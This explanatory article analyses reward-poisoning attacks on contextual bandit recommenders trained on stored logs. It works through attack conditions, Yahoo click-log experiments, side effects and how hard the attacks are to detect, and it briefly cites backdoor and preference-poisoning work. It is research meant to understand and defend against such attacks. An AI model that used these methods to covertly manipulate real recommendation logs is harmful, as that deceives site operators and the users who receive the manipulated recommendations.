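An attacker can make more contexts vulnerable by requiring a smaller margin ε. The limit on the norm is proportional to ε, so in the original four-record log, reducing the margin from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the disk's radius from 5.83 to 0.58. As ε approaches zero, the disk and arm 2's segment both shrink to the origin, but arm 3's line remains. On that line, arm 3's bonus equals the target's, so the target can at best tie with arm 3, and even a weak attack fails.

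More data usually leaves fewer contexts for which the attack is impossible. If the logged contexts of the target arm and any one rival together span the whole space, meaning that every possible context is a weighted sum of them, only the origin is orthogonal to them all. Ma and colleagues expect working systems to have enough data for this, which would let the attacker choose essentially any context. Without contexts, every record of an arm is relevant, and an attacker who can set a reward to any number always succeeds.

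The attack needs far less than full coverage in Yahoo's log. Each context there consists of five nonnegative membership strengths and a constant 1. The dot product of any two contexts is therefore at least 1, so no two are orthogonal. If an article was shown even once, the attacker has some influence over its score for every visitor.

A log that covers more kinds of visitor therefore leaves fewer contexts immune, apart from exceptions like (0, 7, 0). Sites explore to get that coverage, so a site that learns well about all its visitors also exposes more contexts to attack.

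### When articles share their weights

The proof relies on each arm having its own weights. If the site describes each article by a list of numbers and all articles share one list of weights, changing one article's rewards also changes the estimates for others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) studied such systems in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, with an attacker who edits rewards while the system is running. They count an attack as successful only if the system nearly always chooses the target and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of visits.

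Their example has three articles with descriptions (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the attacker wants to promote the article described by (0, 1). The other two descriptions add up to (0, 4), so for any shared weights, the two rivals' estimates add up to four times the target's, and at least one of them is at least twice the target's. The target can therefore win only if its estimate is negative, but its true average reward is 1. Once the site shows the target nearly all the time, genuine rewards keep pulling the estimate back toward 1, and the attacker would have to falsify a fixed share of them forever. If the site drops the article described by (−1, 2), the attack becomes possible, because the attacker can imitate the weights (−2, 1), which keep the target's reward at 1 and lower the remaining rival's from 3 to 0.

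Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into an exact test. The test looks for shared weights of limited size that keep the target's average reward unchanged and give the target the largest possible lead. An attack within their limit on reward changes exists if and only if that lead is positive. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended the test to systems whose choices also affect which situation comes next. They also applied it to linear approximations of more complex simulated tasks. The tasks classed as robust were markedly harder to poison, though the theory gives no guarantee for the original tasks.

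### When rewards must stay between 0 and 1

Theorem 1 allows edits of any size. If the logged contexts are nearly orthogonal to x*, the entries of p_a are tiny and the attacker may need enormous rewards, which a click log cannot contain. The condition for rewards limited to between 0 and 1 is stricter, and is derived here rather than taken from the work of Ma and colleagues.

An arm's estimate for x* is the sum of its edited rewards, each multiplied by its entry in p_a. The estimate is highest when every record with a positive entry has reward 1 and every record with a negative entry has reward 0, and lowest when these are the other way round. Let P_a be the sum of the positive entries of p_a and N_a the sum of the negative ones. The attacker can then move arm a's score anywhere from b_a + N_a to b_a + P_a, but no further. A strong attack is possible if and only if

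b_{a*} + P_{a*} ≥ ε + b_a + N_a for every a ≠ a*

No edit can lift the target far enough above a rival for which this condition fails. When the condition holds for every rival, the attack can succeed, because the attacker can give the target its highest score and every rival its lowest at the same time. These extreme scores need only rewards of 0 and 1, so the condition is the same when rewards must be valid clicks. Anyone with the log can check it by adding up the entries of p_a, without solving the quadratic program.

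In the news site example, suppose λ = 1 and LinUCB's α is 2.36. If n politics readers have seen an article, P is n/(n + 1), N is zero and the bonus is 2.36/√(n + 1). The attacker wants the site to show politics readers the older article that 9,999 of them have seen. Even with a click in every record, that article scores only 1.02. A new article that only three politics readers have seen has a bonus of 1.18, so it scores at least 1.18 even with no clicks, and no set of flipped clicks can put the older article first.

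If rewards could take any value, the attacker could succeed by setting the new article's three rewards to about −1.4, assuming the new article has no clicks yet and the older one has 1,200.

The little-seen article is an obstacle only because it is a rival. If it were the target, its large bonus would help the attack. On this site, an attack with a small enough margin can fail only if fewer politics readers have seen some rival than have seen the target, or if no politics reader has seen either article.

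This protection is weak in two ways. The new article's high bonus makes the site show it to politics readers, so its bonus will be much smaller after the next retraining. Five showings in total would reduce its lowest score to 0.96 and make the attack possible, although the attacker would need about 8,300 flips. The protection also depends on a large α. If the operator tunes α below 1, no bonus on this site can exceed 1, and the attack is possible with a small enough margin whenever at least one politics reader has seen the target.

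*Beyond Reward Suppression* describes the same obstacle for bandits without contexts. A rival's average reward cannot fall below the lowest allowed reward, so the target can win only if the rival's bonus is small. In that setting, however, the attacker can add records, and each one shrinks the bonus.

The closest published parallel to the condition above is for several learners that train on one stored log. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) let the attacker edit rewards within a fixed range. They require the target actions to win under every model that is plausible given the edited log, which is stricter than requiring the highest UCB score. The attack is always possible if every combination of situation and actions appears often enough in the log, but it is impossible against some learners if even one combination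 is missing. For a single learner with 20 arms, no contexts, an error probability of 5% and a negligible margin, 24 records per arm are enough by their formula.

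## How many rewards had to change in the experiments?

In 2018 Ma and colleagues tested their attack on simulated data and on a log of clicks from Yahoo's front page. Both tests attacked OFUL, and the target was always the arm with the lowest UCB score for the target context, which usually requires large changes to the rewards. Every attack succeeded. Their theorem guarantees success when a log has plenty of data and rewards can take any value, so the tests are mainly useful for measuring how much the rewards have to change.

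### The simulated bandit

The simulated bandit had five arms, each with ten random weights of norm 1. Ma and colleagues drew 1,000 random contexts, also lists of ten numbers with norm 1, and computed the reward each arm would give in each context, with noise of σ = 0.1. For each context they picked one arm at random, favoring arms with higher rewards, and logged only that arm's reward. The preference was mild, since an arm whose reward was 0.3 higher than another's was only about 1.35 times as likely to be picked. Every arm therefore had plenty of records, around 200 on average. They set λ to 1, δ to 0.05 and the margin to 0.001.

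The experiment had 100 trials, each with new weights, a new log and a new target context. All 100 attacks succeeded, which was guaranteed because each arm had about 200 random contexts.

The effort ratio, by contrast, could have been high or low. It is the norm of the reward changes divided by the norm of the original rewards, and its median over the 100 trials was 0.26. A typical logged reward had a size of about 0.33, so the norm of all 1,000 rewards was about 10.5, and at the median ratio the changes had a norm of about 2.7.

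### What an effort ratio of 0.26 means

The effort ratio compares two lengths and does not count the rewards that changed. Ma and colleagues misread it when they concluded that the attacker has to manipulate only "about 26% of the rewards". Changing every reward by 26% of its size gives a ratio of 0.26. If all the rewards have the same size, setting 6.8% of them to zero and leaving the rest alone also gives 0.26, because 0.26² = 0.068.

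The true share of altered records in the simulation was probably well above 26%. In the five-arm trial described earlier, the attack raised the score of arm 2 and lowered those of arms 3 and 5. The smallest change to an arm's score spreads over every record with any influence on it, so the attacker altered practically all the records of three arms, or around 600 of the 1,000 if the arms had equal shares. (Ma and colleagues print arm 5's score after the attack as 0.641, which cannot be right, since it would beat the target's 0.605. The earlier table has the value that the program implies, 0.604.)

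A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, gives the size of these alterations. Suppose an arm has m records whose contexts point evenly in all d directions, as they nearly do here. Then X_aᵀX_a is about m/d times the identity matrix. If m is large enough for λ not to matter much, this gives

‖p_a‖² ≈ d/m

for a target context of norm 1. Moving the arm's score by s takes a change of norm |s|/‖p_a‖, which is now about |s|√(m/d). Spread over m records, that comes to about |s|/√d for a typical record. In the five-arm trial, the target's score rose by 0.508 and those of arms 3 and 5 fell by 0.355 and 0.214. With d = 10, the typical alteration was therefore about 0.16 on the target arm, 0.11 on arm 3 and 0.07 on arm 5.

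### Longer logs

The typical alteration, |s|/√d, does not depend on m. An arm's estimate for x* works much like an average, and to raise an average by a given amount, the attacker has to raise the entries by that amount however many there are. A longer log just means more entries to alter. If a log of n records is divided evenly among K arms, the norm of the whole change is about

‖Δ‖ ≈ √(n/(Kd)) · √(Σ s_a²)

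where the sum runs over the arms that move. The norm grows with the square root of the log, so an attack on four times as many records needs a change of twice the norm.

The norm of the original rewards grows in the same way. If q is the average squared reward, it is √(nq), and n cancels from the effort ratio:

‖Δ‖/‖y‖ ≈ √(Σ s_a² / (Kdq))

For the five-arm trial, Σ s_a² is 0.43 and q is about 0.11, so the formula gives 0.28, close to the median of 0.26. With 4,000 records instead of 1,000, the norm of the change would rise from about 2.9 to 5.9 and the norm of the rewards from 10.5 to 21, so the ratio would still be about 0.28. This assumes that the scores have to move equally far in both logs. That is roughly true with enough data, because the arms' scores settle near their true average rewards, and the gaps between those averages do not depend on the log.

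The effort ratio from a small log is a fair guide to the ratio for a larger log of the same kind, but the norm of the change is not a good guide to the larger log's norm. Ma and colleagues measured effort in only one simulated setting, so they could not have seen this difference.

### The Yahoo log

The second experiment used R6A, a data set Yahoo released to researchers. It covers about 46 million visits to the front page in the first ten days of May 2009, and describes each visitor with the six numbers explained earlier. Editors kept adding and removing articles, but the experiment needed a fixed set of arms, so Ma and colleagues used the period from 7:25 to 10:35 on May 1, when the same 20 articles stayed available. The attacker could edit the rewards of the first 8,000 visits, and later visits served as test data. If visits arrived evenly, the first 8,000 took about six minutes.

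Li and colleagues, who collected this log, wrote in 2010 that Yahoo set aside a random sample of visits and showed each of these visitors an article drawn at random from the pool, rather than one chosen by a bandit algorithm. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) explained why such a log is valuable for testing a new algorithm. Researchers keep only the visits in which the algorithm would have picked the article that Yahoo showed. Because Yahoo picked at random, the click rate in those visits is a fair estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved live.

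Other users of R6A describe it the same way. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) describes a pool of 20 articles, each equally likely to be chosen. *contextual* (2018), which introduces a software package of that name, puts the pool at 19 to 25 articles, depending on the time. With 20 articles, each should have about 400 of the 8,000 records, and rarely fewer than 360 or more than 440. Ma and colleagues do not report the actual numbers.

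The experiments targeted three contexts: the most frequent in the test data, one of intermediate frequency, and one that occurred only once. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the experimental results.

| | Most frequent context | Middle context | Least frequent context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the test data | 5,508 | 106 | 1 |
| Target article | No. 8 | No. 3 | No. 8 |
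| Rewards flipped | 82 | 9 | 19 |
| Share of the 8,000 records | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Effort ratio | 0.572 | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| Increase in the log's total clicks | 33% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of the target article's records | about 21% | about 2% | about 5% |

The 26% effort ratio is not the share of rewards that the attacker changed. If it were, the first effort ratio would mean that the attacker changed 57% of the rewards, when the actual share was 1%.

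The number of visitors affected varied much more than the number of flips. If the site had used the poisoned policy on all the test data, the 82 flips would have led it to show article 8 to 5,508 visitors with the target context, or about 67 per flip. The 19 flips for the rarest context would have affected one such visitor.

All the flips turned non-clicks into clicks on the target article. The attacker changed no rewards for the other 19 articles, partly because the best rounding thresholds were low, at 0.0449, 0.1911 and 0.0439 for the three contexts. Values above the threshold round to 1, so a small increase is enough to turn a non-click on the target into a click, whereas a click on another article stays a click unless the relaxed attack lowers it from 1 nearly to 0.

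### One percent of records, a third more clicks

When rewards are 0 or 1, the squared norm of the changes is just the number of flips, and the squared norm of the original rewards is the number of clicks. The effort ratio is therefore

√(flips / clicks)

This is enough to calculate the number of clicks in the original log, which Ma and colleagues do not state. For the most frequent context, √(82/clicks) = 0.572 gives 251 clicks, and the same number reproduces the other two ratios. With 8,000 visits, 251 clicks is a click rate of 3.1%. This rate is plausible, since *Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) found a rate of 3.4% for randomly chosen articles in a much larger sample of Yahoo's log.

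The 82 flips changed 1% of the records but raised the number of clicks from 251 to 333, and all the new clicks went to article 8. That article was shown about 400 times, so at an average click rate it would have had about a dozen clicks before the attack. It may well have had fewer, since it scored worst for the target context. Afterward it had around 90, and its click rate had risen from about 3% to more than 20%. A random sample of the records would contain about one false reward in a hundred, but a simple chart of clicks per article would make the attack obvious.

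The attack on the middle context is a better example of a small change. Nine extra clicks might nearly double the target's total, but an article shown about 400 times can gain or lose seven clicks by chance.

### Were 82 flips necessary?

Every context in this log contains the constant 1, so changing all of an article's rewards from 0 to 1 would raise its estimate for any visitor by about 1. The entries of p_a, which give each reward's effect on the estimate, therefore add up to about 1. Rounding flips the non-clicks with the largest entries. If the target article had about 400 records, flipping the 82 most influential ones must have raised its estimate by at least 82/400, or about 0.2.

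That is a large gain for an article on a site where the average click rate is 3%. In the 2022 comparison, the best algorithm reached only 4.5% by choosing articles to suit each visitor. Because articles were displayed at random, they had similar amounts of data and therefore similar exploration bonuses, so the target had little to make up besides the difference in click rate.

A likely explanation is that rounding flips whole groups of similar records at once, as described earlier. Ma and colleagues report that the flipped records had contexts very similar to the target context, and that the flipped rewards overlap in their plots for the 82 and the 19 flips. Both observations fit this explanation but don't prove it. In any case, the three published counts are upper limits on the number of flips an attacker needs. The sorting method described earlier would give the exact minimum.

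### How far the Yahoo result reaches

The Yahoo experiment consists of three attacks on one six-minute log. Ma and colleagues did not repeat it with other mornings or other sets of articles, so it is unclear whether 9 or 82 flips is closer to the usual number. The context with 106 visits needed fewer flips than either the most common or the rarest context, so a context's frequency alone is not enough to predict how many flips it needs.

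The number of flips needed grows in proportion to the size of the log, because it is the square of a norm that grows with the square root of the log's size. R6A averages about 4.6 million visits a day. If the gap between the target and the leading article stayed the same, poisoning a full day's log would take about 47,000 flips at the rate for the most frequent context and about 5,000 at the rate for the middle one. The gap would probably be smaller, because chance strongly affects the click rates in a six-minute log. An article with a true click rate of 3% can easily show a rate of 1.5% or 5% after 400 visits, and more data would remove most of that spread.

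The attack may require fewer changed rewards on a site that runs a bandit than it did in the experiments, where articles were displayed at random. Such a site would have shown an unpopular article less often, so the article would have fewer records. Its score would start higher because its exploration bonus would be larger, and each added click would raise the score more.

Ma and colleagues tested only one algorithm, OFUL. For the Yahoo data, they set its noise parameter σ to ¼, although the standard guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1 requires ½. The lower value makes the bonuses smaller but probably changes the results little, because the articles had similar bonuses.

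How much the attacker knew matters more. The simulated attacker had every record and every setting, and aimed for the target article to win by only 0.001. Ma and colleagues did not test an attacker with part of the log or a wrong value of λ. They also measured success only by whether the retrained system chose the target article, and did not estimate how many real clicks the site would have lost. The method that Yahoo's researchers published in 2011 could have estimated this loss for the most frequent context. About 275 of that context's 5,508 test visits probably showed article 8, and Ma and colleagues could have compared the real click rate on those visits with the rate for the article OFUL would otherwise have chosen.

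The visit counts in the paper do not add up. Ma and colleagues give 243,667 visits for the whole period, 8,000 in the editable log and 163,667 in the test data, which leaves 72,000 unexplained. The error is more likely to be in the test data than in the size of the log, and an error there would not affect the number of flips. The published percentages of flipped rewards fit a log of 8,000 visits. A log of 80,000 would make the counts add up, but 251 clicks would then be a click rate of 0.3%, a tenth of the normal one.

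### Tests since 2018

A literature search found no replication of the Yahoo experiment and no newer experiment in which an attacker edits the rewards in a stored log that includes contexts. Ma's 2021 thesis lists the same experiments and the same table of Yahoo results, and adds no second log. When Yang and colleagues reviewed reward poisoning of linear contextual bandits in May 2026, they cited only the 2018 paper and *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020), in which the attacker interferes with a running system.

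Three papers from 2026 study similar attacks, but each differs from this setting in an essential way. *Learning to Attack* (2026) uses contexts and real data, including Yelp reviews and MovieLens film ratings, but its attacker alters the contexts while the bandit is running. The attack got neural-network bandits to choose the target in 47% to 55% of cases, compared with 21% to 33% for the best earlier method. Ma and colleagues' attack gets the target chosen every time for its one context, but it has an advantage in this comparison because its attacker can rewrite the whole log.

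*Beyond Reward Suppression* also uses MovieLens and does poison a stored log, but its attacker adds records instead of editing them, and its bandit doesn't use context. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) leave the logged data alone and alter the model that assigns rewards to it. They too compute the smallest change with a quadratic program. Carefully chosen changes to two publicly available models that score images succeeded almost every time, while random changes failed. They also proved that the necessary change shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The rough formula for the simulated bandit also predicts this, because with more dimensions the average rewards of random arms lie closer together, which leaves the target a smaller gap to close.

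## Which other visitors get different recommendations after the attack?

The site uses the same log to choose articles for every visitor, so an attacker who edits it to target one kind of visitor also changes what some others see. Ma and colleagues point out that these side effects can help the attacker by spreading the attack to more people, or hurt the attacker by making the attack harder to hide.

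### The side effect fraction

Suppose the site retrains once on the original log and once on the edited one. Let a(x) be the arm it picks for context x in the first case and a′(x) the arm it picks in the second. The side effect fraction is

∫ 1[a(x) ≠ a′(x)] P(x) dx

where the term in front of P(x) is 1 if the two arms differ and 0 if they are the same, and P is the distribution of contexts. A common context therefore counts for more than a rare one. Every change counts, including a switch between two arms that are not the target.

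Nobody can check every possible context, so Ma and colleagues draw a random sample of m contexts and compute the share whose arm changes. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With 1,000 contexts and a true share of 0.3, the error is typically about 0.015.

### How the change spreads

Editing arm a's rewards by Δ_a shifts its estimated weights by V_a⁻¹X_aᵀΔ_a. In the smallest attack, Δ_a is proportional to p_a = X_aV_a⁻¹x*, so the weights shift along the direction

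g_a = V_a⁻¹X_aᵀX_aV_a⁻¹x*

If the attack moves the arm's score for the target context by s_a, its score for any other context x moves by

s_a · (xᵀg_a) / (x*ᵀg_a)

The effect on another visitor is thus proportional to the inner product of that visitor's context with g_a. If the arm's past visitors were spread evenly in all directions, g_a points the same way as x*. The scores then stay the same for visitors whose contexts are at right angles to x*. For visitors whose contexts point away from x*, the attack lowers the target arm's score and raises its rivals' scores.

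In the earlier example with two articles, the attack raised article A's estimate for politics readers (1, 0) by 0.255 and lowered B's by the same amount, so the difference between their scores moved by 0.51 in A's favor. Both articles had equal numbers of politics and sports readers, so g_a points along (1, 0) for both, and the estimates for sports readers (0, 1) don't change. For a reader with mixed interests, whose context is (0.6, 0.8), the difference moves by 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.306 in A's favor.

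Whether this reader sees a different article depends on what the sports readers clicked. Suppose three of the nine sports readers who saw A clicked on it, and two of the nine who saw B clicked on it. Before the attack, B's lead with the mixed reader was then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, so the attack puts A ahead. If instead two had clicked on A and three on B, B's lead would have been 0.38, and B would stay ahead after the attack.

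Because of that small difference in the log, the attack would change the recommendation for 87% of mixed readers in the first case and 6% in the second, if those readers were spread evenly over the directions between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The first case also shows that an attacker cannot always avoid side effects. No edit to the rewards can get A recommended to politics readers without changing the recommendation for some other visitors. The two articles have equal bonuses and their estimates are linear in the context, so once A has the higher score for both politics readers and sports readers, it also has the higher score for every mix of the two.

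### Contexts that are multiples of each other

Ma and colleagues proved two propositions about side effects. First, if the attack changes the recommended arm for a context x, it makes the same change for cx, where c is any positive number. Multiplying a context by c multiplies every arm's estimate and bonus by c, so the ranking of the arms stays the same. The affected contexts therefore form rays from the origin. Second, if the target arm wins by at least ε for x, it also wins by at least ε for cx whenever c is greater than 1, because its lead is multiplied by c.

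Ma and colleagues call these results weak because they don't determine how many rays the attack affects. The results give no information about the contexts in either experiment, because no two different contexts lie on the same ray. The simulated contexts all have norm 1, so each ray contains only one. In Yahoo's log, the last number in every context is 1, so no context is a multiple of a different one.

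### Side effects in simulations

Ma and colleagues first illustrated the attack's side effects with three arms and two-dimensional contexts. Arm 1 was the target. The three arms' scores for the target context were −0.419, 0.192 and 1.013 before the attack. After it, they were 0.290, 0.192 and 0.289, according to Ma's 2021 thesis. The recommended arm changed for 31.5% of all contexts.

If the data is evenly spread, the published scores let us roughly reconstruct which visitors were affected. Two arrangements of the arms give a fraction close to 0.315. In both, about 6% of all visitors stopped getting the target arm because their contexts pointed away from the target context. Others switched from arm 3 to arm 2, even though the attack did not change arm 2's data.

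The main simulations drew contexts and weights evenly from all directions, with 2,000 records in each log. The target was again the worst arm for a random target context. Ma's thesis labels the settings behind each median:

| Arms | Dimensions | Median side effect fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.249 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.317 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.435 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.035 |

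The mechanism explains the first median almost exactly. With two arms and equal bonuses, a straight line through the origin separates the visitors who get one arm from those who get the other. The attack rotates this line until it just passes the target context. The line starts at a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees from that context, so the median rotation is 45 degrees. That rotation sweeps over two opposite 45-degree sectors, which together make up a quarter of the circle, so the median is 0.25. Visitors in one sector switch to the target arm and those in the other switch away from it. The target arm's total audience therefore stays the same size, so an operator who only counted how often the site showed each arm would not notice the attack.

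Ma and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that side effects do not grow with the number of arms. However, the five-arm result in two dimensions is higher than all three, so side effects were not constant across the arm counts. The amount of data per arm also varied, from about 1,000 records with two arms to about ten with 200, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the number of arms.

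### Why more dimensions mean fewer side effects

The fall from 0.435 to 0.035 occurs because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The inner product of two random contexts of norm 1 has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.07 in 200. An attack that moves an arm's score by s for the target context therefore moves it by only about s/√d for a random visitor.

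The gaps between the arms' scores also shrink as d grows, which by itself would make recommendations easier to change. But s shrinks with them, because the attack only has to close gaps of that size. So the ratio of a random visitor's shift to the gap it would have to close still falls like 1/√d. A rough calculation on this basis, which is not in the paper, gives a side effect fraction of 0.46/√d for five arms. That is 0.10 for 20 dimensions and 0.03 for 200, close to the measured medians. For two dimensions it is 0.33, which is too low because the shifts are too large for the approximation.

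*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses the same geometry for a different attack. The attacker adds one invented record in a random direction. If there are many dimensions, that direction has little in common with the genuine data. Adding it to any later input triggers the prediction the attacker wants. The paper proves that if the genuine data do not vary in that direction at all, a poisoned linear model makes the same predictions as a clean one on ordinary inputs.

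An attacker who can only edit rewards cannot confine the effect to the target so completely. The attack needs logged visitors who have something in common with the target, and it also changes the scores for people like them.

### Side effects on Yahoo's front page

Ma and colleagues measured the side effects of the three attacks on Yahoo's log across the 163,667 test visits. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

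| | Most frequent context | Middle context | Least frequent context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect fraction | 0.539 | 0.075 | 0.504 |
| Visits with a changed recommendation | about 88,000 | about 12,000 | about 82,000 |
| Changed visits per visit with the target context | 16 | 116 | about 82,000 |

The attack on the least frequent context targeted a single test visit but changed the recommendation for half of all visits. It needed 19 flipped rewards, while the attack on the most frequent context needed 82 and changed only slightly more recommendations.

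The rough formula predicts about 0.19 for these six-dimensional contexts, but it assumes contexts are spread evenly in all directions. Yahoo's contexts all point in broadly similar directions, so raising an article's score for one visitor tends to raise it for most others.

Nineteen extra clicks on an article shown about 400 times raise its click rate by nearly five percentage points, on a site where the average is about 3%. The article then looks attractive to a large part of the audience. The nine flips for the middle context raise the rate by only about two points, which is enough to change the recommendation only where the article was already fairly close to the leader.

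Rounding probably made the two large side effects worse, since it can flip many more rewards than the attack needs. An attacker who used the fewest possible flips might affect far fewer people. Ma and colleagues did not test this.

### Can an operator notice?

Ma and colleagues suggest that a defender could use side effects to detect an attack. They consider the attacks on the most and least frequent contexts easy to detect, but not the attack on the middle one. They also warn that side effects will be a poor signal in applications with many dimensions. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) similarly argues that targeted poisoning in general is harder to detect because it barely lowers a system's overall performance.

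How much contexts overlap depends on the features they share as well as the number of dimensions. The simulated contexts had no features in common, but real descriptions of visitors often do. If every context contains the same constant, or if most visitors share a few strong traits, contexts will overlap no matter how many other numbers they contain. A site with very detailed data about its visitors may also run its bandit in few dimensions, as Yahoo did.

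A bigger obstacle is that the operator cannot compute the side effect fraction without the original log. The operator can compare recommendations from before and after the retraining, but some would differ even without an attack, because the log has grown and readers' interests have changed. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much recommenders keep or change their behavior when they are retrained. Its preliminary tests on book data from GoodReads, which covered three types of algorithm, suggest that the amount of change depends on the type. An attack that changes 4% or 8% of recommendations would be noticeable on a very stable system, but not on one where retraining normally changes more than that. Ma and colleagues did not measure how much OFUL's recommendations change in an ordinary retraining.

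They also left open how an attacker could minimize side effects. One partial method is to pick some contexts and require that each keep its current recommended arm. The problem is still a quadratic program, but these requirements can conflict with the attacker's goal, as they do in the first case of the two-article example.

### Several target contexts

On a site with 20 articles, repeating the attack's constraints for each of 50 target contexts gives 50 × 19 = 950 constraints, which a solver can still handle easily.

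Adding a second target can require only a slightly larger change to the logged data. In the two-article example, suppose B had the extra click from sports readers, and the attacker wants both politics readers and the mixed readers (0.6, 0.8) to see A. The norm of the smallest real-valued change rises from 1.20 for one target to 1.23 for both. But A now also leads B among pure sports readers, whom the attacker did not target.

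The attack can also be impossible for several target contexts together, even if it is possible for each one alone. Suppose all arms have equal bonuses and the attacker targets both x and −x. Any lead the target arm has at x becomes an equal deficit at −x, so the attack can't succeed at both. In general, with equal bonuses, all the target contexts must lie strictly on one side of some flat boundary through the origin. Yahoo's contexts always do, because the last number in each is 1. If the target article's records cover all six dimensions and rewards can take any value, an attacker could promote the article to every visitor by sufficiently increasing its weight on that constant.

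Ma and colleagues note that the problem is more complicated if the set of target contexts is infinite or very large. An infinite set gives infinitely many constraints, so the attacker has to find the context where the target arm's lead is smallest. If the target arm had no exploration bonus, its lead over each rival would be a concave, or dome-shaped, function of the context. In a bounded region with flat sides, the smallest lead would then be at a corner, so the attacker would only need to check the corners. The target's bonus curves the other way, so the smallest lead can be inside the region, where it is harder to find. A cautious attacker could leave the target's bonus out of the constraints and impose them only at the corners. This guarantees success throughout the region but may require a larger change to the log.

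An attacker who wants every visitor to see the target doesn't need a list of contexts. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, the attacker targets a running system and replaces the rewards of every arm except the target with random noise that averages zero. The true average rewards are all positive, so the target becomes the best arm in every context. In 2020, this attack and a variant made bandits choose the target more than 94% of the time on average in tests with film ratings from MovieLens and joke ratings from Jester.

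More recently, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues studied attackers who specify what a running system should do in every situation it will reach. Their test has a separate constraint for each situation and each rival action, and standard solvers can handle it when there are finitely many of both. Their theory also covers continuous ranges of situations, where the constraints must hold almost everywhere. If no attack can produce the exact behavior the attacker wants, their method lets the attacker accept any of several actions in some situations, which may make an attack possible.

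## Does the method work against other learners trained on stored data?

The attack on a linear contextual bandit is a quadratic program because the bandit's estimates are weighted sums of the logged rewards and the rest of each score does not depend on the rewards. Many other learners share these properties, at least in part. Since 2018, researchers have adapted the attack to bandits that ignore contexts, systems that plan several steps ahead, bandits whose rewards come from a scoring model, and language models trained on people's preferences. None of these studies covers another kind of contextual bandit, though a short derivation extends some of their results to one.

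### Bandits without contexts

A news site with no information about its visitors can judge an article only by its average reward, and every record of the article counts equally toward that average. In 2019 Liu and Shroff derived the offline attack for three standard bandits of this kind. Let ȳ_a be the average of arm a's m_a rewards after the attack.

When an epsilon-greedy site is not exploring, it shows the article with the highest average. (The epsilon in the name is the share of random choices and has nothing to do with the margin ε.) The attacker's program is

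minimize Σ_a ‖Δ_a‖²

subject to ȳ_{a*} ≥ ε + ȳ_a for every a ≠ a*

A UCB site adds an exploration bonus to each average, so the constraint becomes

ȳ_{a*} + 3σ√(ln t / m_{a*}) ≥ ε + ȳ_a + 3σ√(ln t / m_a) for every a ≠ a*

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and t is the number of the next round.

Both programs have a solution whenever rewards can take any value. The attacker can leave the target arm alone and subtract the same amount from all of a rival's rewards until the rival's score is ε below the target's, then do the same to the next rival. One record per arm is enough. Liu and Shroff point out that other algorithms that rank arms by their averages, such as explore-then-commit, are vulnerable for the same reason. Explore-then-commit shows every arm equally often for a while and then settles on the best.

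The smallest change shifts all of an arm's rewards by the same amount, because each reward has weight 1/m_a in the arm's average. This follows from the earlier calculation for contextual bandits. For epsilon-greedy with a tiny margin, the arms whose averages change all end up at the average reward of their combined records. If the site has rarely shown the target, the target's average rises almost to the leader's, which hardly falls.

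When each reward must be either a click (1) or a non-click (0), an attacker facing epsilon-greedy can turn all the target's rewards into clicks and all its rivals' into non-clicks. The averages are then 1 and 0, so an attack always exists for any margin up to 1. Against UCB, an attack may not exist, because a rival's exploration bonus can be too large for these changes to overcome, as in the contextual case.

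No attack can stop an epsilon-greedy site from exploring. On a site with 20 articles and MSN's exploration rate of 33%, only about 69% of visitors would see the target article even if the attack worked perfectly. These are the 67% who get the apparent best article and a twentieth of the 33% who get a random one. The attacker does not need to know the exploration rate, because it does not appear in the program.

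### Thompson sampling

The third algorithm, Thompson sampling, makes every choice partly at random. For each arm, it draws a number from a bell curve centered on the arm's average reward, with standard deviation σ/√m_a, and it shows the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few records has a wide curve, so it is sometimes shown despite a low average. The attacker can't guarantee that the target will be shown, so they aim for a probability of at least 1 − δ, for example 95%.

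The exact probability is an integral over a product of K − 1 functions, which is awkward as a constraint. Liu and Shroff replace it with a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The target loses only if at least one rival draws a higher number, so it is enough to require

Σ_{a≠a*} Φ( (ȳ_a − ȳ_{a*}) / (σ√(1/m_a + 1/m_{a*})) ) ≤ δ

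where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Each term is the probability that one particular rival beats the target.

The changes that satisfy this constraint form a convex set. Φ is S-shaped and convex to the left of zero, and each term's argument is at or below zero when the target's average is at least as high as the rival's. If a rival's average were higher, its term alone would exceed ½ and break the constraint, so every change that satisfies it lies in the region where all the terms are convex. Their sum is convex there too, and the points where a convex function stays below a fixed level form a convex set. The attacker can make the sum as small as needed by lowering all the rivals' averages far enough, so a solution always exists.

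The union bound counts some events twice, when several rivals beat the target at once, so the attack may be slightly larger than necessary. Liu and Shroff also give a stricter version that is a true quadratic program. It divides δ equally among the K − 1 rivals, which turns the constraint into

ȳ_{a*} − ȳ_a ≥ z·σ√(1/m_a + 1/m_{a*}) for every a ≠ a*

where z is the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ/(K − 1). Each rival now has its own margin, which is large when there is little data.

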